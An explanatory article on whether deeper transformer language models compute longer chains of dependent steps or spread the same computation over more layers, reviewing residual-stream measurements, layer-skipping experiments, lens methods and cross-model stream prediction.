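# Do deeper language models compute more, or spread the same computation over more layers?

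## What a layer does, and two ways to use more of them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that share one design but have their own trained weights. The number of layers, called the model's depth, varies a good deal. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists 28 layers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the open Qwen2.5 family and 64 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

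Deeper models generally score higher on benchmarks, with diminishing returns. It is less clear what the extra layers do, because *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) and the analyses that followed it found that the later layers of many open models contribute little to the computation after them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then adds to this vector without changing its length. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the "residual stream" and describes it as a channel that all the layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself.

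A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from their streams to the token's own stream. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately and, roughly speaking, processes the information that attention has gathered.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, describe Pre-LN (short for pre-layer-normalisation) as the predominant arrangement in modern language models. Each block normalises its input, meaning that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and adds its output to the stream without rescaling it. Write h(l) for a token's stream after layer l, and h(0) for its starting vector. Layer l then does the following:

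```
a(l)  = Attention( Norm( h(l−1) ) )
h'(l) = h(l−1) + a(l)
m(l)  = FeedForward( Norm( h'(l) ) )
h(l)  = h'(l) + m(l)
```

After the last layer, L, an output layer normalises h(L), scores every token in the vocabulary against it and turns the scores into probabilities.

The contribution of a layer is what it adds to the stream, c(l) = a(l) + m(l), which is the same as h(l) − h(l−1). Because each step is an addition, the final stream is just a sum:

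```
h(L) = h(0) + c(1) + c(2) + … + c(L)
```

What a layer writes into the stream stays there until another layer cancels it. Layer 40 can therefore directly read what layer 3 wrote, and the design doesn't force layer 41 to use what layer 40 wrote. Suppose layers 41 to 80 of an 80-layer model used only what the first 40 layers had written. Their contributions would add together, and no chain of dependent results could be longer than 41 layers. The number of layers limits how long such a chain can be, but how close a trained model comes to that limit has to be measured.

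Because the stream is additive, researchers can also inspect a model's prediction before the final layer. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to h(l) at an intermediate layer and reads off the probabilities. This method assumes that middle layers write in the format the output layer expects. Training does not guarantee this, so an unintelligible reading at layer 10 is only weak evidence that layer 10 has done nothing useful.

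### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

One pass is a single run through the stack, which processes all the tokens so far in parallel and predicts one next token. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and rightward through the text, never back down. Attention in layer l reads other tokens' streams as layer l−1 left them, so a layer can read only what earlier layers have written, except that its feed-forward block also reads the output of its own attention block.

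A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, across tokens and across the dimensions of each vector, but parallel work can't replace a step that needs the previous step's result. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this with circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. A computation can be broken into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A function's circuit depth is the smallest depth of any computation of that function that stays within a reasonable limit on the total number of operations. Without the limit, a giant lookup table could hold the answer to every possible input, and hardly any serial work would remain.

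For a transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and a text of T tokens, their upper bound on this depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D). The logarithms appear because numbers can be added in parallel pairs, so summing 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds. Doubling the number of layers doubles the bound, while doubling the width barely raises it. So if a problem needs a long chain of serial steps, the number of layers matters much more than the width. The bound describes what the architecture permits, and a model can fall far short of it.

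The obvious way to compute ((3+4)×2)−5 has three steps, each of which needs the result of the one before: 3+4=7, 7×2=14 and 14−5=9. For a transformer to do this in a single pass, one layer has to combine the 3 and the 4 and write 7 into the residual stream, a higher layer has to combine that 7 with the 2 and write 14, and a still higher layer has to combine the 14 with the 5 and write 9. The intermediate results can be stored at different tokens (the 7 perhaps at the first closing bracket), but the order of the layers still applies across tokens. If the feed-forward block of layer 10 writes the 7, layer 11 is the first that can use it.

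The number of layers a calculation needs depends on its longest chain of dependent steps, not its total number of operations. Computing (3+4)×(2+5) takes three operations but only two layers, because one layer can do both additions and the next can multiply the results.

A model could also reach the right answer without working through the steps in order. It could multiply out the bracket and add 6, 8 and −5 all at once, which shortens the chain, or it could have memorised the answer. With a single digit in each of the four places, there are only 10,000 expressions of this shape, but with numbers from 0 to 999 there are a trillion, far too many to store. A correct answer on small numbers is therefore poor evidence that the layers worked through the steps in order, and testing this requires looking at what each layer did.

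Questions about facts can have the same structure. Answering "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" takes two hops, where a hop is one step in a chain of facts or relations that must be combined to reach an answer. The first hop goes from the novel to Mary Shelley, and the second goes from Mary Shelley to her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft. Mary Shelley is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the question doesn't name.

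A model can get past the limit of a single pass by using chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate reasoning as text before it answers. Once the model has written "3+4=7", the 7 is an input token on the next pass, and layer 1 can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only in this way. That information has to fit into discrete words. The question about depth concerns what a model computes within one pass, without chain of thought.

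### Composition and spreading

Csordás and colleagues ask whether deeper models combine more features into higher-order computations that a shallow model could not perform, or "merely spread the same kinds of computation out over more layers".

Composition here means that later layers compute new results from the results of earlier layers, as in the arithmetic above. A deeper model that composes has room for longer chains of these steps, so it can solve some problems that a shallower model can't. Spreading means that a deeper model does the same computation as a shallower one over more layers. The deeper model may well be more accurate, but it doesn't gain a new kind of step.

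Spreading can happen in two quite different ways, and Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, set them apart. In smooth refinement the layers take small steps along one continuous path. The update rule of a residual network has the same form as the simplest numerical method for following a curve, which moves a short distance in the current direction, looks again, and moves on. More layers mean shorter steps and a closer fit to the curve. In averaging there is no path to follow. Similar layers each make a noisy estimate of the whole change that the stream needs, each adds a small share of its estimate, and the errors partly cancel. (Liu and colleagues call these procedural assembly and ensemble averaging, and their name for composition is compositional assembly.)

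The two forms of spreading lead to different curves for loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Only part of the loss depends on depth. The rest comes from the model's width, the amount of training data and the unpredictability of text. Liu and colleagues make the following argument about the part that depends on depth.

Under averaging, each of L layers adds an error of size about 1/L. If the errors are independent, they add up like a random walk, so their total is about √L times the size of one error, or 1/√L. Near the minimum, the loss in excess of that minimum is proportional to the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/L and halves when the depth doubles.

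Under smooth refinement, each step misses the curve by about 1/L², because both the length of the step and the change of direction within it shrink as layers are added. If the errors are independent, they total √L × 1/L². Squaring this gives a loss of 1/L³, so doubling the depth cuts this part of the loss to an eighth. If the errors all point in the same direction, they total 1/L and the loss falls as 1/L². These rates hold only for a model that has finished learning the path. Earlier in training, each layer's error comes mostly from imperfect fitting, and smooth refinement also gives a loss of roughly 1/L.

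Composition has no such general formula. How much each extra layer helps depends on how much of the data calls for longer chains.

The table lists what each account predicts. It uses relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers, so layer 20 of 80 is at 0.25.

| | Composition | Smooth refinement | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which layers of a shallow and a deep model resemble each other | Those with the same layer number; the deep model's additional layers have no counterpart | Those at the same relative depth | Those at the same relative depth |
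| Size of each layer's update in a deeper model | About the same in the early layers; the additional layers make updates of their own | Smaller, roughly as 1/L | Smaller, roughly as 1/L |
| Direction of neighbouring updates | No general prediction | Similar | Largely unrelated |
| Harder problems | The stream goes on changing in later layers, while on easy inputs it settles early | Same use of layers as on easy ones | Same use of layers as on easy ones |
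| Depth-dependent loss as layers are added | Depends on the data | About 1/L³ after full training | About 1/L |

Most of these predictions come from Liu and colleagues. Csordás and colleagues also make the one about matching layers. They reason that if a deep model does something new, a shallow model's activations should predict it poorly, so the number of deep-model layers that one can predict from the shallow model should be close to the shallow model's layer count. The entry for averaging in that row is an inference. If every layer adds a similar share of the total change, the stream has covered about a quarter of the distance after a quarter of the layers, whatever the depth.

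Matching layers, measuring update sizes and testing models on harder problems can distinguish composition from spreading, but not the two forms of spreading from each other. Telling those apart requires the direction of the updates or the loss curve, and a loss that falls as 1/L is ambiguous when training may have stopped early.

The row on harder problems also needs care, because a question can be hard without requiring a longer chain of dependent steps. It may depend on a rare fact or involve long numbers. The cleanest tests vary only the number of dependent steps.

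Both accounts can also be partly true of the same model. Liu and colleagues describe a weaker kind of composition in which layers form groups, each group does a different job, and the layers within a group work by averaging. Extra layers would mostly enlarge the groups. On nearly every row of the table, such a model would look like it spreads the same computation over more layers, but it would still carry out a short chain of distinct steps.

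### Effective depth

Effective depth is the number of layers that do more than adjust the current prediction. If an 80-layer model has an effective depth of 50, its last 30 layers only adjust a prediction that has already begun to form. Researchers don't agree on how to measure effective depth, and their measures differ so much that comparing figures across studies makes little sense.

Hu and colleagues apply three cut-offs to a single trained model. The first is the layer at which contributions switch, on average, from pointing against the existing stream to pointing along it. The second is the layer at which the distance between the logit lens reading and the final prediction falls to half its maximum. The third is the layer at which the five likeliest tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and Hu and colleagues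 call the measures somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens.

Wang and colleagues use the term to mean the amount of sequential computation a model can exploit, and they judge it by how much additional layers help under a controlled compute budget. This requires training a set of models of different shapes, and it does not directly show which layers of a given model are idle.

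Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compare the stream after each layer with the stream after every other layer and condense the similarities into one number. For a model with L layers, the number is 1 if all the streams are alike and L if they are all unrelated. But each stream is a running sum of the layers' contributions, so the streams after layers 40 and 41 share forty contributions and differ by one. They would look alike even if no two contributions had anything in common. In that idealised case the number is 2L/(L+1), which is 1.98 for 80 layers and below 2 at any depth. Gahtan and colleagues therefore warn against taking a low value as a sign that a model leaves most of its layers unused.

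## What each layer adds and which later layers use it

Any estimate of effective depth depends on simpler measurements of how much each layer of a trained model adds to the residual stream, in which direction, and whether later layers use it. Csordás and colleagues made all these measurements on the same set of open models. The question of effective depth had come up partly because late layers seemed expendable. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed blocks of late layers, and after a little further training the models did about as well as before on question-answering benchmarks.

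### The models and the prompts

Most of the measurements use ten prompts from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Csordás and colleagues chose maths because solving such a problem should require combining intermediate results, and because earlier studies had found that models were generally robust to skipping or swapping layers, with maths tasks the main exception. If later layers build on earlier results in any task, they should do so in maths. But ten prompts is a small sample that could easily miss a mechanism few problems require.

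The models come from three open families: Llama 3.1 from Meta (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), Qwen 3 from Alibaba (8, 14 and 32 billion) and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. The evidence comes mainly from Llama and Qwen. The abstract states the findings for all three families together, but the paper's list of limitations still describes a case study on Llama and Qwen models. OLMo 2 would be the most informative check of the three because it is not a Pre-LN model. It normalises after the attention and feed-forward blocks rather than before them, according to documentation from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. If a pattern held equally well in OLMo 2, it could not be peculiar to Pre-LN models.

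### How large each contribution is

For each layer, and for its attention and feed-forward blocks separately, Csordás and colleagues divide the norm (length) of the vector it adds by the norm of the stream it reads. This ratio is more useful than the raw size because each block normalises its input, so adding a vector of length 5 can change a lot for the next layer if the stream has length 10, but changes little if it has length 100.

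In the Llama models, this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the stack. The second half of the layers changes the stream much less than the first half, except for the last few layers. The Qwen 3 models fit this pattern less well. Their later layers' contributions are steadier, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model uses all its layers, with the early ones adding less than the late ones.

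Some decline is to be expected even if every layer does equally important work. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to everything before it. The stream's length then grows with the square root of the number of layers, to about 16 after ten layers, 32 after forty and 45 after eighty. The ratio falls from about 0.32 to 0.16 to 0.11, though no layer has changed its behaviour. A gradual fall is therefore weak evidence that late layers do less. A sudden drop halfway up is harder to explain in this way, and it is the more interesting part of the Llama result. (The growth of the stream is also one proposed cause of weak late layers.)

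Size also doesn't show whether later layers use what a layer adds. A layer may add very little length when it writes one intermediate result into a direction that later layers read, while another may add a lot of length that no later layer reads.

### In which direction each contribution points

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Csordás and colleagues compute it between each contribution and the stream it joins. They interpret a value near zero as the layer writing something new, a negative value as erasing something already in the stream, and a positive value as strengthening what is there.

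The average is mostly near zero or negative in the first half of the stack and turns positive around the middle. The pattern is similar in all the tested models, including the large Qwen 3 model whose contribution sizes look different. One interpretation is that the first half writes and clears features, and the second half mostly amplifies a result the first half has already produced.

Cosine similarity alone can't show how much of a layer's contribution is new, though. Take a stream with only three directions, currently at (6, 6, 0), and a late layer that adds (2, 0, 2). The cosine similarity is 0.5, so the layer counts as strengthening existing features. But half of the contribution's squared length is in the third direction, where the stream was zero, so that half is new. If the layer adds (−2, 0, 2) instead, the similarity is −0.5 and the layer counts as erasing features, although it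 adds just as much new content. A layer that adds (−2, 2, 1) has a similarity of zero and appears to write only new features, although eight-ninths of its squared length shifts the balance between the two directions already in use. Real streams have thousands of directions, which leaves far more room for such mixtures. The similarity does switch from negative to positive in these models, but that does not rule out new results in the second half of the layers.

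Comparing whole streams would be even less informative. In Llama 3.1 70B, the streams after neighbouring layers often have a cosine similarity close to 1, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to a known tendency of transformer vectors to crowd into a narrow range of directions. Gahtan and colleagues found that such figures depend little on training. They computed their stream-similarity measure, as a share of the number of layers, for trained models and for the same architectures with random weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.046 trained and 0.035 random, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.037 and 0.036. In the Qwen3.5 models, the trained score was lower than the random one but of the same general size.

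### Skipping a layer

Size and direction only describe what a layer writes. To find out whether anything later depends on it, Csordás and colleagues intervene. They run a prompt normally and record every layer's contribution. Then they run it again with one layer, s, switched off, so that the stream passes through unchanged, and record the contributions of all the layers above s. For each later layer l they compute how much its contribution changed, relative to its original size. With a tilde for the run without layer s:

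```
skip layer s:     h̃(s) = h̃(s−1)

change(s, l)  =  ‖ c(l) − c̃(l) ‖  /  ‖ c(l) ‖       for l > s
```

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and layer l normally adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5. When layer s is skipped, layer l adds (3, 1) instead. The difference is (0, 3), which has length 3, so the change is 3/5 = 0.6. The change is 0 if skipping s doesn't affect what layer l adds, and 1 if it makes layer l add nothing, because the difference is then (3, 4) itself. The change can also exceed 1. If layer l instead adds (−4, 3), which has the same length as (3, 4) but is at right angles to it, the difference is (7, 1) and the change is about 1.41. The published plots cap the value at 1.

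Because the measure is relative, a layer that normally adds (0.3, 0.4) and now adds (0.3, 0.1) also scores 0.6, although the stream has changed only a tenth as much. This works because the aim is to detect dependence between layers, not to measure how much that dependence matters for the answer.

An 80-layer model such as Llama 3.1 70B has 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. For each pair, Csordás and colleagues skip the earlier layer and record the largest change in the later one over all token positions and prompts. The changes are smaller in the second half of the model than in the first, and skipping a late layer has little effect on the layers above it.

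They then skip the layer only for tokens up to a chosen point in the text and measure the change only at the tokens after it. Without this restriction, two late layers could affect each other merely because both adjust the prediction at the same token. A partial result that the model reuses later in the text, like the 7 it computed at a closing bracket, has to reach the later token through attention. At the later tokens, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B has almost no effect on later layers or on the model's predictions.

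The late layers matter a good deal for the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues show this by measuring the largest change in the output probabilities over all tokens, including those where they skipped a layer. This is compatible with the previous finding because the output layer can directly read what layer 60 wrote, whether or not layers 61 to 80 use it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers does important but mostly independent work, refining the probabilities for the next token.

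Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, doesn't change the pattern much. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, every layer matters somewhat more for future predictions, but the gap between the two halves of the network remains.

The architecture explains part of the decline towards the top. Layer 80's output can't reach another token within the same pass because no attention block comes after it, and only one comes after layer 79. But a shortage of later layers can't explain the drop near the middle. Layer 45 has 35 layers above it that could carry its output to later tokens, and they barely do.

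The future-token test also misses composition that happens at a single token. For example, a model might work out a bridge entity at the last word of the question and use it two layers later at the same token. Only the all-token test can catch this. The absence of an effect is therefore weak evidence unless the two tests agree. In the second half of the Llama models they broadly agree, though the all-token test shows a weaker contrast.

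### What skipping can get wrong

Models are not trained on streams with one layer's contribution missing, so a large change in later layers after a layer is skipped may be a response to unfamiliar input rather than a sign that they use that layer's output. Normalisation adds to the problem because it rescales the whole stream. If the stream is (10, 1) and an early layer contributed (8, 0), skipping that layer leaves (2, 1), and the second coordinate after normalisation rises from about 0.10 to 0.45. Every later layer that reads this coordinate then gets a value about 4.5 times too large, even though the skipped layer added nothing to it. Early layers that write large vectors can therefore look more widely used than they are.

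The first layer is an extreme case, since removing it ruined the predictions of every model tested in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024), whatever its size or family. The paper suggests that the first layer is an extension of the initial token lookup, and that without it later layers receive input in a form they can't use. The result is stronger evidence about the format of the residual stream than about how many later computations use the first layer's results.

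The small effects in the second half, by contrast, may understate how much later layers depend on the skipped layer. If layers 50 and 55 both write the same result, skipping either one leaves a copy for the layers above, so both seem unused. Only skipping the two together would show that later layers depended on them. In a related effect called self-repair, later layers compensate for a missing one. A test that looked only at final predictions would miss this, but the ratio used by Csordás and colleagues should detect it, because a layer that compensates changes its own contribution.

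Taking the maximum over positions also makes a low score more convincing than a high one. Suppose skipping one layer changes a later layer by 0.9 at a single token and by 0.02 at the other 999. The average change is about 0.02, yet the score is 0.9, the same as for a pair of layers that interact strongly at every token. So a high score in the first half shows only that at least one token in the ten prompts depended heavily on the skipped layer, while a low score in the second half shows that none did.

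Finally, the test keeps the text fixed. When a model writes its own text, a late layer can change the next word, which becomes input for every later pass. Skipping that layer could then greatly affect future tokens, though not within a single pass. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found a similar contrast. When models were scored on the likelihood they assigned to existing text, pruning most layers preserved performance and only the first few were critical. When the models had to generate text, the middle and deeper layers were indispensable for reasoning and long-range coherence. Late layers can therefore contribute little to later computation within a pass and still be necessary when a model writes out the solution to a maths problem.

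Comparing the two halves of a model can also hide single layers that matter a lot. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) zeroed out one layer at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems. Zeroing out layer 23 in the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 in the Llama models, reduced accuracy substantially, and far more than zeroing out neighbouring layers. The same layers stood out on both datasets and after different kinds of post-training.

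### When the final prediction takes shape

If the second half of the model refines a prediction, some form of that prediction should be visible before the second half begins. Csordás and colleagues look for it with the logit lens. At each layer, they measure how far the logit lens prediction is from the model's final output, and how much the five most likely tokens in each overlap. The predictions begin to resemble the final output around the middle of the model, at roughly the depth where the layers' effect on future tokens fades.

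The match in depth supports their account, but the logit lens works poorly on the layers below that point. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the tuned lens, which applies a linear translation to the stream at each layer, trained so that the output layer's reading comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In early layers, the logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first, while the tuned lens mostly ranks very common ones first. Averaged over many texts, the tuned lens gives common tokens about the same probability as the final layer does, but the logit lens gives them far too little.

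Logit lens output that first makes sense at layer 40 may therefore reflect a change of format rather than the start of a prediction. The skipping test does not depend on the format, so it is better evidence for a change midway through the model.

### Pairs of layers that build on each other

Skipping a layer changes everything above it, so layer 10 may affect layer 30 only through its effect on layer 20. To find direct dependence, Csordás and colleagues subtract layer s's contribution from the input to layer l alone and leave the rest of the run unchanged. They then measure how much layer l's own contribution changes, using the same ratio as before.

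```
normal input of layer l:     h(l−1)
altered input of layer l:    h(l−1) − c(s)
```

In the Llama models, strong effects on future tokens appear in isolated pairs of layers, which are often not adjacent. Csordás and colleagues take these pairs as a sign of mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. An attention head in one layer records, at each token, which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

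This is composition, so the models do build new results on earlier ones. The tests don't settle whether the second half of a deep model adds longer chains of this kind. The isolated pairs also show that a chain may skip many layers, so we can't infer the number of steps from either the number of layers between two steps or the number of layers in use.

### The exception of Qwen 3 32B

In the largest Qwen 3 model in the study, which has 64 layers, skipping an early layer barely changes what other early layers do at later tokens, so the early layers seem to work independently of each other, at least in how they use earlier tokens. From around layer 40, a relative depth of about 0.6, the model starts to combine information across tokens, and nearly all the earlier layers matter. The model therefore does not divide into an active first half and a less active second half. In the local test, much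 of the combining happens in a single layer, which reads what many previous layers have written and moves it to later tokens at once.

Models like Qwen 3 32B are a partial exception to the general picture. Their layers up to the middle do not form a chain in which each uses the one before, and layers well past the middle rely heavily on what earlier layers computed. Tests on Qwen 3 32B alone would not have suggested that the second half does little but adjust the output.

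Every layer having a use isn't good evidence for deep composition. If forty layers each add information independently and a later one combines it, the chain of dependent steps might be quite short. As in the other models, skipping the last layers of Qwen 3 32B has a weaker effect on future predictions. The smaller Qwen 3 models behave more like Llama, with less contrast between the first and second halves of their layers. It is unclear why the largest one differs, and with only three sizes from one family, it is hard to say whether size is the reason.

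### Four stages of inference

An older account, by Lad and colleagues, divides the layers into more groups. They removed single layers, and swapped neighbouring ones, in four GPT-2 models from OpenAI and four models from Pythia, an open research series. These models are small by current standards, with 12 to 48 layers. Averaged over a large body of text, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Most of the damage came from changing the first and last layers, while changing the middle layers had little effect.

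Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one. If layer 21 needed a result from layer 20, running layer 21 first should disrupt its computation, so neighbouring middle layers apparently do not depend on each other much. This is not evidence about layers further apart, where the isolated pairs in the Llama models were often found.

From these results, together with measurements of attention and of individual neurons, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

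- In **detokenization**, early layers join fragments of words and names into units. Attention in these layers concentrates on nearby tokens. In one Pythia model, a particular attention head in layer 2 moves information from the first fragment of a long word to the last one.
- In **feature engineering**, the layers build up information about meaning. A simple classifier that reads the stream can best tell whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences at the middle layers. The logit lens at those layers still gives a very spread-out prediction, so the information is there before the model uses it to predict.
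- In **prediction ensembling**, from about the midpoint, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common. They peak at around 85% of the depth, and many of them together predict better than any one of them. 
- In **residual sharpening**, at the very end, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens take over, and the prediction narrows.

To study the last two stages, Lad and colleagues also ran some layers twice. Repeating a block of five layers in the second half of the model made the final prediction more concentrated, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth improved benchmark scores. These results are consistent with late layers making adjustments that the model can apply again, and are hard to reconcile with each late layer performing a distinct step.

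The later two stages fit well with what Csordás and colleagues say about the second half. The findings are harder to reconcile for the earlier stages. Lad and colleagues find that a model tolerates the loss of almost any middle layer, while Csordás and colleagues find that layers in the first half strongly affect those above them. Much of the difference comes from what they measure. Lad and colleagues count how often the top prediction survives across a million tokens, and Csordás and colleagues record the largest change in a later layer's contribution at any token in ten prompts. A layer can strongly affect another layer at a few tokens and still leave most predictions unchanged.

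Csordás and colleagues also question one of the patterns used to identify the stages. Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention paid to the previous five tokens falls gradually through the stack. Later layers may be gathering context from further back or spreading attention over more tokens, and neither would show that they have stopped integrating information. Lad and colleagues themselves call the boundaries between stages approximate, and say that a single layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

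### Guess, then refine

Gupta and colleagues more recently traced how the prediction itself develops, using the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the", ranked first in more than 75% of cases after the first layer, but in about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early candidates had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all the early candidates that were rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern guess-then-refine. In their account, common tokens rank first in the early layers because those layers have too little context to do better, and later layers replace them.

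The early-layer result may simply show that the stream contains little relevant information yet, not that the model makes a guess which later layers use and revise. The tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction as well as it can from the stream. If the stream after layer 1 contains very little about the context, the best match is close to the overall frequency of tokens, with "the" near the top. Gupta and colleagues tested for bias in the probe by training a version that gave "the" a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers. That supports their claim that the early streams themselves favour common tokens, but it doesn't test whether any later layer uses the guess.

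Their evidence on multiple-choice questions goes further because it includes an intervention. In the first half of the stack, the valid options (A, B, C and D, say) rise to the top of the ranking, and in the second half the model settles on one of them. To check this, they took the stream at the answer position while the model was judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. The layer where the switch happens matched the tuned lens reading for three of the models but not for Llama 3 8B, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral", which wasn't an option, among the top candidates.

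The intervention shows when the model has settled on a set of possible answers, but not whether later layers reason about which one is right, since the residual stream could already hold the information that decides between them. Still, the choice among the options is visible only in the second half of the model, and choosing B over C is the whole task. If late layers do make that choice, then "refining the probabilities" includes more than adjusting an answer already chosen. Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful to spend half a model on matching the exact distribution, when only the few likeliest tokens matter in practice. Gupta and colleagues' result suggests that the order of those few tokens is still unsettled well into the second half.

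Gupta and colleagues also find that different tokens settle at different depths. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, words like "the" first reach the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reach it closer to layer 20. When Pythia 6.9B recalls a fact with a three-token answer, the first token reaches the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. They interpret this as the models using more depth for more complex tasks.

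However, a token that the model predicts only in a later layer does not necessarily require a longer chain of dependent steps. "York" is easy to predict after "New", and "the" is easy to predict almost anywhere, because both need little information from the rest of the text. A noun may not be predictable until attention has brought in the relevant context, even if no extra step is needed after that. When the model gets a fact wrong, answers of several tokens no longer take more layers than answers of one token.

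## Whether a deeper model is a stretched version of a shallower one

Skipping layers or measuring their contributions can show that the top half of a model does little for later computation. But Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 80, divide into much the same two halves, so these methods can't show whether a model with more layers does anything that a smaller one doesn't. Answering that requires comparing two models directly, which Csordás and colleagues did by trying to predict the residual stream of a deeper model from that of a shallower one.

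### Predicting one model's stream from another's

Both models come from the Qwen 2.5 family, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. They need the same tokenizer so that every token has a stream in both. They should also be trained independently, because a close match would mean little if the small model had learned by imitating the large one. Csordás and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5 over the newer Qwen 3 because, among pairs small enough to fit on one graphics card, it offered the wider gap in the number of layers.

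When both models read the same text, each token has a vector after every layer of the small model and another after every layer of the large one. For each pair of layers, m in the small model and l in the large one, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map, a matrix that turns the small model's vector into a guess at the large model's vector. With 28 layers on one side and 48 on the other, that makes 1,344 maps, and training them took 80 days of GPU time. With h for the small model's stream and H for the large model's, the error of each map is:

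```
error(m, l)  =  ‖ H(l) − M(m, l) · h(m) ‖  /  ‖ H(l) ‖
```

If the large model's vector is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the map returns (6, 5), the error is 3/10 = 0.3. The error is 0 for a perfect map and 1 for a map that always returns zeros.

Suppose we did this with a 4-layer model and an 8-layer model. The invented numbers below show which layer of the 4-layer model best predicts each layer of the 8-layer model, and with what error.

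| Layer of the 8-layer model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching: best match in the 4-layer model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Stretching: error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Composition: best match in the 4-layer model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Composition: error | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

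If the 8-layer model is a stretched copy of the 4-layer model, the 4-layer model predicts all eight layers well, and its best-matching layer moves up by one for every two layers of the 8-layer model. On a grid with one model's layers along each side, the low errors form a diagonal from corner to corner. If the 8-layer model instead composes, adding new computation on top of the shallower model's, its first four layers match the layers with the same numbers in the 4-layer model. Layers 5 to 8 have no counterpart, so layer 4 is always their best predictor, and the error rises over these layers.

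The Qwen pair showed a clear diagonal, with layers at the same relative depth predicting each other best. The middle of the 28-layer model, for example, corresponded to the middle of the 48-layer one. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations.

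### What the diagonal can hide

The experiment covers one pair of models, which differ in width as well as depth. Csordás and colleagues say it needs repeating on different and deeper models.

The error measure is a bigger problem, because it is insensitive to small additions. Suppose the large model's stream has length 10 and includes one new intermediate result, of length 1, in a direction of its own. A map that misses this result but gets everything else right has an error of only 0.1. Yet a later layer could read that direction, and the whole chain of steps could depend on it.

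A large component that all tokens share makes this worse. Suppose every vector in the large model has length 13 and consists of a fixed part of length 12, the same for all tokens, and a part of length 5 at right angles to it that depends on the token. A map that always returned the fixed part would have a relative error of 5/13, or about 0.38, while carrying no information about the token. A large shared component is plausible because transformer streams tend to occupy a narrow range of directions.

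Neither effect explains the diagonal. A fixed vector is about equally easy to predict from any layer of the small model, so it lowers the errors without changing which layer matches best. The correspondence by relative depth is probably real, at least for the larger directions in the stream. But even if the small model predicts most of the large model's stream, it doesn't clearly follow that the large model computes nothing new.

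A linear map can also do a small part of the computation itself. If the small model stores a 3 and a 4 as distances along two separate directions, and the large model stores their sum, a matrix can add them, so the 7 counts as predictable even though the small model never computed it.

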